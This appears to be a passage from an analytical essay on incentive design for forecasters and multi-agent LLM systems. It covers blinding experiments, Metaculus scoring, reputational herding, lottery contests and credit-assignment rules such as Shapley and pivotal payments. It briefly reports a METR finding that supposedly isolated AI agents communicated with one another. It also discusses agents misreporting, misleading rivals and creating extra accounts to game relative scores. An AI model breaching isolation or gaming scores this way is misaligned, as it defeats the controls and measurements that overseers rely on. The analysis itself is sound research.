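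Users with access to the full page were individually more accurate, by about a quarter of a cent per share, and their forecasts varied 11 percent less. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, which seems far too low. A simple sign test gives about 0.02, which is still fairly good evidence that blinding improved the average more often than it hurt it.

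In a pilot covering 13 of the announcements, the researchers also compared users' blind forecasts with the same users' revised forecasts. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies, less accurate for two and tied for one. However, the two averages differed by half a cent per share or less for 11 of the 13 companies. The largest difference favored revision, which cut the error for the drug company Gilead by 2.9 cents. As a result, the mean error across the 13 companies was 22.9 cents both before and after revision. Revising made the individual forecasts more accurate for ten of the companies, so in this small sample the reveal helped individual users with very little loss of accuracy in the group average.

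The results convinced Estimize to initially hide other users' forecasts on every stock from November 2015. It told users that an estimate could be less accurate than their peers' average and still improve the consensus. Da and Huang compared 1,641 stocks before and after the change. Estimize's consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7 percent of the time before the experiment and 64.1 percent of the time after the switch. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the rise was smaller, from 62.4 to 66.7 percent, and could be due to chance. Estimize kept no group of stocks on the old system, so other changes on the site or on Wall Street may explain part of the improvement. The experiment is better evidence of the effect of blinding because it used random assignment.

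### Reading other agents' assessments before voting

Estimize users gave a single number, but language-model agents often share whole assessments, which gives them more to learn from and copy. In the fault-finding study, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by running an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a procedure to see what each contributes.

Each agent's assessment covered its own work, its observations of the others and a list of suspects. The agents voted privately, either blind or after reading a summary of everyone's assessments, and each could name several components. The summary ended with a list of components that several agents had flagged. In the full procedure, agents could also question one another before voting. The researchers used three models on three sets of cases: failure logs from various systems, a simulated rehabilitation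 clinic and a simulated trading firm.

| Cases and model | Verdict right, blind votes | Verdict right, after reading | Verdict right, after questioning | Unanimous votes, blind and after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% | 0%, 55% |
| Trading firm, GPT-OSS 120B | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% | 0%, 43% |
| Trading firm, GPT-OSS 20B | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% | 4%, 30% |
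| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 39%, 69% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% | 10%, 62% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% | 31%, 79% |
| Failure logs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 27%, 57% |
| Failure logs, GPT-OSS 120B | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 23%, 69% |
| Failure logs, GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6% | 46.3% | 50.4% | 36%, 73% |

Reading the assessments made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and case set. It significantly lowered the accuracy of the group's verdict only in the trading firm cases, where the largest drop was 49 points. The share of DeepSeek's individual votes there that were exactly right also fell, from 35 to 9 percent. But individual votes became more accurate in six of the nine combinations, so more unanimity did not reliably mean higher or lower accuracy.

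In the trading firm, the agents copied in an unusual way. After reading the assessments, GPT-OSS 120B kept the true culprit but added a component that was not at fault in 82 percent of its votes, and DeepSeek did so in 36 percent. A vote for two components gave each nearly full support. If ten of the firm's twelve agents name the culprit and eleven name the same innocent component, the group blames the innocent component.

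Letting the agents question one another broke up their unanimity in eight of the nine pairs, but it didn't restore their independent judgement. In eight pairs, the votes named more components and were less often exactly right. With DeepSeek in the trading firm, the share of exactly right votes fell further, from 9 to 3 percent, but the accuracy of the group's verdict recovered by 30 points because the agents no longer all wrongly suspected the same analyst. In the clinic, questioning lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points with every model. The full procedure was never significantly better than blind voting, and in the trading firm it used four to six times as many tokens.

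For the trading firm and the failure logs, the researchers reran only the vote and kept each agent's assessment the same, so comparing blind votes with votes after reading is a fair test of how the reading affected the vote. The size of the loss generalizes less well, because the trading records happened to contain a conspicuous but harmless anomaly that drew everyone's suspicion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest leaving out the list of components that several agents flagged, or asking each agent for a single cause. They haven't tested either. Removing the list would hide how popular each suspicion was, but the agents could still work that out by counting how often the assessments name each suspect.

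### Hidden periods on Metaculus

Metaculus began hiding its community forecast, a median of users' forecasts, because tournament entrants could win money by copying it. Entrants used to see the forecast at all times. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot that copied it on every question would have come first in one tournament and won about 15 percent of the prize money. Ten people running the same bot could have taken most of the money without contributing anything.

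In November 2021, Metaculus introduced a hidden period at the start of each tournament question, during which nobody sees the community forecast. It also made prizes depend on how much of this period an entrant had a forecast in place, so a bot that waits for the reveal wins nothing. A bot could still enter 50 percent during the hidden period and copy the community forecast afterwards. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that this bot would have finished in the bottom half if the community forecast had been hidden for 20 to 30 percent of each question's duration. Metaculus eventually reveals the forecast because it also wants to give the public an accurate, up-to-date forecast.

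Users have an incentive besides prizes, because Metaculus also ranks them by a baseline score. A forecast of 50 percent scores zero and a perfect forecast scores 100. Christian Williams, answering a user on behalf of Metaculus, acknowledged that someone who always copied the community forecast would get a high baseline score, and said that hidden periods reduce the problem somewhat.

Hiding the community forecast when a question opens probably doesn't reduce the reward for copying much on long questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a user's score is an average over the whole time a question is open, with zero for any time before their first forecast. Metaculus gave the usual hidden period as two to three days, though some tournaments used weeks. If a question is open for 90 days and the community forecast is equally good throughout, a user who waits three days and then copies it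 gets about 97 percent of the score they would have earned by copying from the start.

Metaculus has proposed a leaderboard based on peer scores, which compare users with one another, that would count only each user's last forecast before the reveal. Copying after the reveal would then earn nothing, and users wouldn't have to keep updating. The *Scores FAQ* describes a similar measure, the spot score, which uses the forecast in place at one moment, by default the reveal.

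A contest can also base its prizes on early forecasts and score later ones separately. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* based its rankings and $10,000 in prizes on the forecasts in place on January 17. Entrants could update their forecasts for the rest of the year, but the updates counted only on Metaculus's own leaderboards. An early deadline doesn't make forecasts blind, though, because entrants can still copy the community forecast if they can see it before the deadline.

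### Scoring the blind answer and the revision

Suppose the five agents in the bill example first report probabilities blind, then see all five reports and revise. The organiser gives each answer its own quadratic score. If the other four agents have investigated, an agent can expect these scores:

| What the agent does | Blind answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates, then ignores its peers | 0.790 | 0.790 |
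| Reports 0.5 blind, then relies on its peers' four signals | 0.750 | 0.862 |
| Investigates, then combines all five signals | 0.790 | 0.879 |

The blind score rewards evidence an agent found itself, while the revised score rewards good use of everyone's evidence and hardly distinguishes an agent that investigated from one that didn't. If the organiser published only the sum of the two scores, the agent that did no work would rank above the one that investigated and ignored its peers, even though only the one that investigated supplied new information.

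An agent's own signal adds 0.040 to its blind score but only 0.017 to its revised score. If getting the signal takes effort worth 0.035, as before, the agent won't investigate when only the revision counts. It will investigate when only the blind answer counts, but then it has no reason to revise carefully. Counting both scores in full makes the signal worth 0.057, which is enough to justify the effort, while averaging them makes it worth only 0.028. If the two weights have to add up to one, the blind answer needs at least 79 percent of the weight for the agent to investigate.

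In the 90-day question with a three-day hidden period, the blind forecast counts for about 3 percent of the score. The comparison is a little unfair to Metaculus, since news comes out while real questions are open and users can earn their later scores by following it. Still, a brief hidden period followed by months of scoring gives users little reason to do their own research at the start.

Rewarding agents for how much they improve between the two answers would encourage them to give a worse first answer on purpose. An agent that believes 0.7 but reports 0.3 lowers its expected blind score by 0.16, which raises its expected improvement by the same amount. Rewarding the two scores separately avoids this, because each is proper on its own.

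### Shared training, shared sources and leaks

Blinding does not remove the errors that agents share because of their training. Copies of a typical small model that could not see each other's answers already had an error correlation of about 0.9.

Competing developers may also build on the same few models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 forecasting bots. It hid the bots' forecasts, and it hid a human professional team's forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. But in a survey of the bots' makers that excluded Metaculus's own bots, the ten highest-placed respondents had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Combining the best bots' forecasts improved results at first, but results began to worsen at around ten bots. Shared errors would limit the benefit of adding bots, although the decline could also have come from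 adding weaker ones.

Agents that never see each other's answers may still read the same news or consult the same outside forecast. Estimize's blind users could all see the Wall Street consensus, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding only one source of agreement. An organiser can give agents different documents to read, but some agents may then miss an important fact.

Answers can also leak if forecasters talk to each other or find a prediction market on the same question, or if software agents have access to the same files. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. An organiser can test for leaks by giving one agent false evidence that points to an unusual wrong answer. If other agents submit the same answer, information has probably leaked between them.

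## Does ranking agents against each other stop copying?

An organiser who can't keep answers hidden can try to make copied answers worthless, for example by subtracting a rival's score from each agent's own. An agent that copies its only rival then scores zero, however good the answer is.

But getting zero for a copy doesn't make investigating more attractive, because subtracting a number that the agent can't influence never changes which of its options is best. In the bill example, an agent that can see a blind peer's report expects a quadratic score of 0.79 if it copies, and 0.819 if it also gets a signal of its own. Subtracting the peer's expected 0.79 turns these scores into 0 and 0.029. The gap is still 0.029, so an agent that needs effort worth 0.035 to get a signal still copies.

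The rule saves the organiser from paying for the copy, but it also stops rewarding the original. If the second agent always copies the first, their scores are always equal, so the first agent gets zero whether it investigates or just reports 0.5. Its signal was worth 0.040 under individual scoring and is now worth nothing, so neither agent has a reason to investigate.

### Copying the average

A copier with more than one rival can score above zero. Suppose two agents report 0.5 and 0.9, and a third that knows nothing about the question reports their average, 0.7.

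| | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Report of 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the two scores | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Copier's report of 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Copier's margin over the mean | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The copier beats the mean score by 0.04 either way. By the same identity as in the four-guess example, this margin equals the variance of the reports, so the copier's advantage grows as the other agents disagree more.

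Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster scored against the average loss should submit the community's average forecast even on questions she knows nothing about. The Brier loss is convex, so the loss of the average forecast can't exceed the average of the forecasters' losses. Submitting the average therefore earns zero or more, while a blank answer earns zero.

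In the bill example, an agent that submits the average of four blind agents' reports expects to beat their mean score by 0.025. Since relative scores add up to zero, the four investigators lose 0.006 each on average, on top of the effort they spent. Each further copier reduces the variance and so earns less than the one before. After one agent has copied the 0.7, a second would still beat the mean by 0.027.

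Copied forecasts also make the aggregate slower to respond to news. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who submit the community average as their own forecast on many questions rarely update it, so their old forecasts dilute new ones.

### Metaculus's peer score

In late 2023 Metaculus introduced a relative score called the peer score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the N other forecasters gave to it, then

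peer score = 100 × [ln p − (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N]

The formula is equivalent to 100 × ln(p / G), where G is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

Metaculus ranks users by their average peer score. It wanted a score that adjusted for question difficulty, so that it could compare people who had answered different questions and reward those who worked hard on a few. If a user has fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus adds scores of zero to reach 40, because otherwise people who had been lucky on a handful of questions ranked highest.

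Copying the average works here too, because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers. In the example above, the copier's peer score is +4.3 if the event happens and +29.4 if it does not. Metaculus acknowledges that its community forecast usually has a positive peer score. However, that forecast is a median, and copying a median can lose points. If three forecasters report 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, someone who copies the median of 0.2 scores +69 if the event doesn't happen but −50 if it does.

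The peer score replaced a relative score that compared each forecast with the median of the others, so a bot that copied the median always got zero. The relative score was a better defence against copying, but most forecasters scored below zero, and Metaculus says that many found this demoralizing. Copying could still win money under the old rule, because an entrant's share of the prizes was proportional to e to the power of their total score, multiplied by the proportion of the time they had a forecast in place. A copier with a total of zero still earned a share, since e⁰ is 1.

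In current tournaments, Metaculus bases each forecaster's share of the prize money on the square of their summed peer scores, and pays nothing for a negative sum. A copier with half the total of a good researcher therefore gets a quarter as much money. But squaring rewards gambling. A guaranteed total of 10 gives a squared score of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 gives 200 on average. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then matters less.

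### Conforming to look competent

Agents may also compete for a good reputation, which can make copying more attractive. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) describes managers who ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputation with employers.

Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that smart managers see parts of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. When two managers agree, this therefore suggests that both are smart, even if both turn out to be wrong.

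Suppose an employer thinks each of two managers has a 50 percent chance of being smart. Smart managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. If the employer assumes that each manager follows her own signal, it will estimate the chance that the second manager is smart as follows:

| Second manager's decision | First manager decided the same | First manager decided differently |
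|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

The second manager looks better by agreeing with the first, whether the decision turns out right or wrong. She therefore has an incentive to copy the first manager even if her own signal points the other way. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* argues that a strong reputation weakens this incentive, because it gives people more confidence in their own signals and protects them if their decisions turn out badly.

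*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that concern for reputation can distort a forecast even when there is nobody to imitate. Suppose everyone expects a number to be about 100, and a forecaster then receives a signal of 120 that is as precise as this shared expectation. Her honest forecast is 110. Clients who take that forecast as honest will infer that her signal was 120. But she expects the true number to be about 110, so she expects to look more accurate if they think her signal was 110. She can make them think so by forecasting 105, the honest forecast for a signal of 110.

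Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that she then can't convey everything she knows. In one equilibrium she says only whether her signal was above or below the shared expectation. Her forecasts are no longer biased towards 100, but they contain less information. When agents answer in sequence and can see earlier answers, coarse answers like these allow cascades to start.

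An organiser can avoid the problem by committing to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors, so that they again do best by forecasting honestly. The result also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. A forecaster who knows she is talented may exaggerate, because talented people's forecasts tend to be further from what everyone expected. In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that reputational herding does not generally require smart people's signals to be correlated.

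This theory has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because people have less reason to move towards a shared expectation when it is weak. The researchers also saw behavior that standard theory does not predict.

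### Exaggerating to win

A contest with one prize has the opposite effect. In the second model of *The strategy of professional forecasting*, many forecasters submit a number at the same time, and those closest to the truth share the prize. Most forecasts lie near the shared expectation of 100, so a forecaster who wins with an unusual number shares the prize with fewer people. If she moves her forecast slightly further from 100 than her honest estimate, she hardly reduces her chance of being right but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share with.

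When her signal is as precise as the shared expectation, she gives the signal a weight of 0.62 instead of the honest 0.50. With a signal of 120, she forecasts 112.4.

| What the forecaster wants | Forecast after a signal of 120 |
|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 110 |
| To look well informed to clients who expect honesty | 105 |
| To win the prize | 112.4 |

This kind of contest discourages copying, since a forecaster who submits the popular answer has to share the prize with everyone else who did. The exaggeration can also help an organiser who takes a simple average. If the truth is 120, the signals of a large group average 120, but honest forecasts average 110 because each forecaster separately adjusts toward the shared expectation. Exaggerated forecasts average 112.4, which is closer to the truth. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting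 Competitions*, cite a similar result by Lichtendahl and colleagues, but add that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

Exaggeration is harder to correct when the organiser doesn't know how much each agent exaggerates. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who think an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports more than 0.9, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and chosen the submission most likely to win a prize.

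Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three forecasters. A forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution behind every question and reported it honestly had a 13.5 percent chance of a prize against 30 others. Her chance rose to 17.3 percent when she misreported how uncertain she was on two of the questions. Distorting a single question helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions.

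### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report always does as well as the honest one.

Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score, each forecaster's chance of winning is

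1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to one. A forecaster's report affects only her own score, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. If the forecaster who believes 0.8 faces a rival who reports 0.9, she expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and a 49.4 percent chance by reporting 0.95.

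Some earlier designs guaranteed honesty only if forecasters treated each other's reports as fixed numbers that carried no information about the outcome. Suppose, for example, that a contest multiplies each forecaster's score by her rival's report. If she thinks the rival always knows the outcome and reports 0 or 1 accordingly, she can earn something only when the event happens, so she should report 1 whatever she believes. The lottery subtracts rivals' scores instead of multiplying by anything they report, so she still does best by reporting honestly, even if she thinks they know things she doesn't.

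But like any proper score, the lottery prevents copying only if forecasters can't see each other's reports. Witkowski and colleagues assume that they all report at the same time. In the example with reports of 0.5 and 0.9, an agent that saw both and reported their average would have a 34.7 percent chance of winning whatever the outcome, slightly more than the 33.3 percent that an equal chance would give it.

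The lottery also rewards skill only weakly. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2 percent chance in a contest of 100. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If outcomes are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100 percent as the number of questions grows.

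The second version keeps forecasters honest only if they think they can learn nothing about the other questions from one question's outcome and their rivals' reports on it. This strong assumption fails when a forecaster is unsure how skilled her rivals are, because their success on one question should make her expect more of them on the next.

### Withholding evidence and misleading rivals

An agent loses nothing by helping a peer under individual scoring, but under relative scoring it loses whatever the peer gains. Suppose two agents each have one signal about the bill, and the first can tell the second its signal before they report.

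| What the first agent tells its rival | Rival's expected score | First agent's expected relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.790 | 0 |
| The truth | 0.819 | −0.029 |
| The opposite of the truth, and the rival believes it | 0.700 | +0.090 |

The first agent loses 0.029 by sharing evidence honestly and gains 0.090 by lying successfully. Rivals who realise this will stop believing each other, so even an honest agent can't inform the others.

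Sempere and Lawsen see signs that forecasters withhold information on forecasting sites. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters at the time had commented on at most 21 percent of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." The comment rates alone are weak evidence, because writing comments takes time and there was no comparison group without relative rewards. Forecasters also have a reason to explain their forecasts, since others may point out mistakes.

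Deliberate deception seemed rare on these sites, and Sempere and Lawsen attribute this partly to the sites' small size. Their examples of deception come from the betting market PredictIt. In 2017 an apparently fake poll showed the musician Kid Rock leading a sitting US senator, and the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. One political scientist suspected that the poll's creators wanted attention more than money.

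An agent can also improve its relative score by creating extra accounts that forecast badly. Suppose five agents each expect a quadratic score of 0.79, so their relative scores average zero. If one of them adds four accounts that always report 0.5, the average it has to beat falls from 0.79 to 0.77. Accounts that made worse forecasts would lower it further. This takes little effort for anyone who can run many copies of a software agent.

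### Rewarding groups and other remedies

Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a selected group of forecasters according to how accurate their joint forecast is. Members would gain by sharing evidence and lose by misleading each other. But they would have less reason to gather evidence, as they would if paid for a correct majority. The last of five pooled signals adds only 0.017 to the group's score. Even an agent that receives the full score would not put in effort worth 0.035 to gather that signal unless the organiser slightly more than doubled the payment. If the organiser also ranks several groups against each other, each group has a reason to withhold its evidence from the others.

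Another of their proposals pays each forecaster for a mixture of her own accuracy and the aggregate's. This also rewards sharing, but only if the organiser pays the score out directly. If the score only determines how forecasters divide a fixed prize, they are rivals again. With direct payment, the organiser can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the scheme unattractive to funders. The scheme also doesn't discourage copying. A simple average doesn't change when a forecaster submits a copy of it, so the copier loses nothing on the part of the payment for the aggregate's accuracy and still profits from the part for her own.

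Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but note that the number of tickets has to rise with accuracy at the right rate. If accurate forecasters get only a few more tickets than average ones, people may as well enter the community median. If they get many more, forecasters again have an incentive to exaggerate.

A useful way to reduce copying is to give any agent that skips a question the community median's score on it. An agent with nothing to add can leave the question blank and do as well as it would by copying, so fewer copies end up in the aggregate. Agents that do answer gain only by beating the median. But an agent that leaves every question blank still gets the median's score for other agents' work. It would not get that score if the organiser rewarded only what each report added to the aggregate.

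## How can a score reward correct information that others lack?

An organiser can pay each agent its marginal contribution, which is the aggregate's score with the agent's report minus its score without it. Suppose the aggregate would be 0.7 without an agent's report and is 0.9 with it. If the event happens, the quadratic score rises from 0.91 to 0.99, and the agent earns 0.08. If it doesn't, the score falls from 0.51 to 0.19, and the agent owes 0.32. An agent that only repeats information the organiser already has earns nothing, because its report doesn't change the aggregate.

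How much a report contributes depends on which other reports the organiser already counts. If two agents submit the same evidence, each report looks valuable only if the organiser leaves out the other. Conitzer analyses three ways to deal with this.

### Three payment rules

In all three, agents submit their evidence and the organiser calculates a probability from it. Let s(C) be the proper score of the probability calculated from the evidence of the agents in group C.

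The sequential rule puts the agents in order and pays each one for improving on those before it:

payment to agent i = s(agents 1 to i) − s(agents 1 to i − 1)

The Shapley rule pays each agent the average of what it would earn under the sequential rule over all possible orders. The pivotal rule treats every agent as if it came last:

payment to agent i = s(all agents) − s(all agents except i)

In Conitzer's three-agent case, agents 1 and 2 have the same evidence and agent 3 has different evidence. Either piece of evidence alone implies that the event has a probability of 0.7, and both together imply 0.9. Suppose the event happens and the prior was 0.5, which scores 0.75.

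| Agent | Gain from its evidence alone | Sequential, in the order 1, 2, 3 | Shapley | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

For the Shapley payments, agent 3 earns 0.16 in the third of the orders where it comes first and 0.08 in the rest. Agent 1 earns 0.16 when it comes first, 0.08 when only agent 3 comes before it, and nothing when agent 2 comes before it.

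The sequential and Shapley rules always pay exactly the group's improvement, which is 0.24 here. The pivotal rule can pay less, as in this case, or more. It pays more in the example where two agents each see one coin and have to say whether the coins match. Neither coin helps alone, but together they raise the score from 0.75 to 1. The pivotal rule pays each agent the full 0.25, so the organiser pays 0.50 for an improvement of 0.25. The sequential rule pays the first agent nothing and the second 0.25, and the Shapley rule pays each agent 0.125.

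Under the sequential and Shapley rules, honest reporting maximises an agent's expected payment if the others are honest and the agent doesn't know their evidence. Under the sequential rule, this still holds if the agent knows the evidence of the agents before it. But an agent that knows what a later agent will submit would want to submit it first.

The pivotal rule keeps agents honest even if they know everyone's evidence, again provided that the others are honest. An agent can't affect the score that the organiser subtracts, so it earns most by making the group's forecast as good as possible. Conitzer proves that only the pivotal rule has both of the following properties. First, an agent that reports alone earns its improvement on the prior. Second, an agent that reports two pieces of evidence earns what it would for the first alone, plus what it would for the second if others had already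 reported the first. An agent therefore earns nothing for evidence that others have also reported.

### What a copier earns

Now suppose agent 2 has no evidence and just copies agent 1's answer. The table compares what each agent earns in this case with what it would earn if agent 2 stayed silent.

| Rule | Agents 1, 2 and 3 if agent 2 is silent | Agents 1, 2 and 3 if agent 2 copies |
|---|---|---|
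| Sequential | 0.16, 0, 0.08 | 0.16, 0, 0.08 |
| Shapley | 0.12, 0, 0.12 | 0.067, 0.067, 0.107 |
| Pivotal | 0.08, 0, 0.08 | 0, 0, 0.08 |

Under the Shapley rule, the copier earns as much as the agent it copied, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. Of the copier's 0.067, 0.053 comes out of agent 1's payment and 0.013 out of agent 3's. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley payments for training groups of language models, claims that duplicating another agent's work earns close to nothing. That is true of the other two rules here, but not of the Shapley rule. Each copy earns less as more are added, but their total rises. Agent 1 would collect 0.12 by submitting its evidence through one account and 0.147 by submitting it through five.

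Under the sequential rule, a copier gets nothing only if the copy arrives after the original. If agent 2 submits agent 1's evidence first, agent 2 gets the 0.16 and agent 1 gets nothing. The organiser therefore needs reliable timestamps and has to keep each agent's evidence hidden from the others until that agent has submitted it. Rewarding whoever submits first also encourages agents to submit evidence before checking it.

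The pivotal rule doesn't need timestamps, but it makes sabotage easy. Agent 2 can wipe out agent 1's 0.08 by copying its answer, without losing anything itself, and it has a reason to do so if the organiser also ranks the agents. An agent that expects to be copied has no reason to investigate. The organiser also gains from a copy, because the total reward it gives out falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

None of the rules on its own distinguishes a copied report from independent confirmation. In Conitzer's model, evidence is never mistaken, so a second report of the same fact adds nothing. But in the bill example, signals are wrong 30 percent of the time, and a second independent "pass" raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.845, which is worth 0.066 if the bill passes. If the organiser assumes that every repeated report is a copy, agents get no reward for checking independently.

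If the organiser makes the opposite mistake and counts a copied "pass" as independent, the aggregate rises to 0.845 although the evidence only supports 0.7. Under the sequential and pivotal rules, the copier then loses 0.021 on average because it has made the forecast overconfident, so it would do better to admit that it has nothing to add. Under the Shapley rule, the copier and the original agent each still gain about 0.01 on average.

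### The sequential rule as a market

The economist Robin Hanson set out his market scoring rule, a practical version of the sequential rule, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003). The organiser displays one shared forecast, which any agent can change. Once the outcome is known, an agent that moved the forecast from p to p′ receives the score of p′ minus the score of p.

The organiser might start the forecast for the bill at 0.5. The first agent has a "pass" signal and moves the forecast to 0.7. The second also has a "pass" signal and moves it to 0.845. If the bill passes, the first agent earns 0.16 and the second earns 0.066. If it fails, the first owes 0.24 and the second owes 0.224.

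The intermediate scores cancel out when the payments are added up, so the organiser pays in total the score of the final forecast minus the score of the first, however many agents took part. If the first forecast is 0.5 and the score is quadratic, this total can't exceed 0.25. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, accordingly describes groups as costing no more than individuals.

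Collecting money from agents that made the forecast worse could be awkward. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that an organiser can avoid this by using an automated market maker to sell securities that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs. Each purchase moves the price, which serves as the forecast, and agents' upfront payments cover any losses they might make.

A market scoring rule gives the same rewards as Conitzer's sequential rule only if each agent can work out the earlier agents' evidence from their forecasts. In the coin example they can't, and the forecast stays at 0.5. Conitzer therefore sketches a market with two kinds of participants. Information agents know relevant facts, such as the mood among a candidate's staff, and probability agents are good at judging what such facts imply.

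The probability agents first settle on a starting forecast. One information agent then states what it knows in ordinary language, and each probability agent in turn can change the forecast. This repeats for each information agent. At the end, each information agent earns the difference in score between the forecasts just before its statement and after the probability agents have responded to it. Each probability agent earns the change in score from its own moves. An information agent that repeats a known fact should earn nothing, because the forecast should not change.

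Conitzer does not analyse the incentives in this combined design. He proposed it in 2009 partly because it was hard to imagine a mechanism that could turn arbitrary statements into probabilities. A language model could now do some of this conversion, but any mistake it made about how to weigh evidence would affect every payment.

### When agents hold evidence back

In a market, an agent can usually trade more than once, so it can choose when to reveal what it knows. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyses the simplest case, in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. The market uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

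If Alice's and Bob's signals are substitutes (each is worth less once the other is known), there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals hers immediately. In the bill example, under the quadratic score, she would expect to earn 0.040 by trading first and 0.029 by trading after Bob. If the signals are complements (each is worth more once the other is known), there is an equilibrium in which she waits until her last turn. In the example with two coins, she would earn 0.25 by trading last and nothing by trading first.

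With more traders, complementary signals can lead everyone to delay revealing information. Chen and Waggoner order the traders by their last chance to trade. They prove that if signals are strong enough complements, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals nothing until the one before it has had its last chance. Most of the information then arrives just before the market closes, which doesn't help an organiser who needs a good forecast earlier.

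Whether signals are complements can depend on the score, as the earlier example with a prior of 0.9 and signals that are right 80 percent of the time shows. (The two rows use different units, so only the comparison within each row matters.)

| Score | Value of the first signal | Value of the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Logarithmic | 0.073 | 0.059 |

Alice would do better to wait under the quadratic score, but she should trade at once under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score has this advantage whenever signals are independent given the outcome, because it makes such signals substitutes.

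An organiser can also discourage waiting by giving each agent only one turn or by paying less for later changes. With the quadratic score in this example, cutting later payments by 30 percent would reduce the value of waiting from 0.019 to 0.013. But no discount would help in the two-coin example, because the first trader would still earn nothing.

### Difference rewards in multi-agent learning

Researchers who train groups of software agents also have to work out which agent deserves credit for a joint result. One solution is the difference reward:

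reward for agent i = result of the whole group − result without agent i

The pivotal rule uses the same subtraction. A related method, COMA, scores an agent's action by comparing it with other actions the agent could have taken.

As with the pivotal rule, the subtraction doesn't change which action is best, but it removes much of the noise caused by teammates. Suppose the five agents in the bill example vote blind and each earns 1 when the majority is right. Training then rewards an agent on 84 percent of questions, including many that it got wrong. But one agent's vote decides the majority only when the other four split two to two, which happens on 26 percent of questions. If the organiser would settle a tie among those four by tossing a coin, the difference reward on these questions is 0.5 for a right vote and −0.5 for a wrong one. It is zero on all other questions.

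A difference reward based on a majority vote can still fail when agents copy. If the other four agents all repeat one answer, the fifth agent's vote can't change the majority, so that agent earns nothing for working independently, even when it alone is right and the group most needs its answer.

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planning agent assigns work to others. Each worker's credit is the accuracy reward for a completed run minus the accuracy reward with that worker removed. The planner receives a share of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, on the grounds that the exact value takes too much computation. But the method removes only one worker at a time from the full team, so it is closer to the pivotal rule, and two workers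 that did the same job would both receive no credit.

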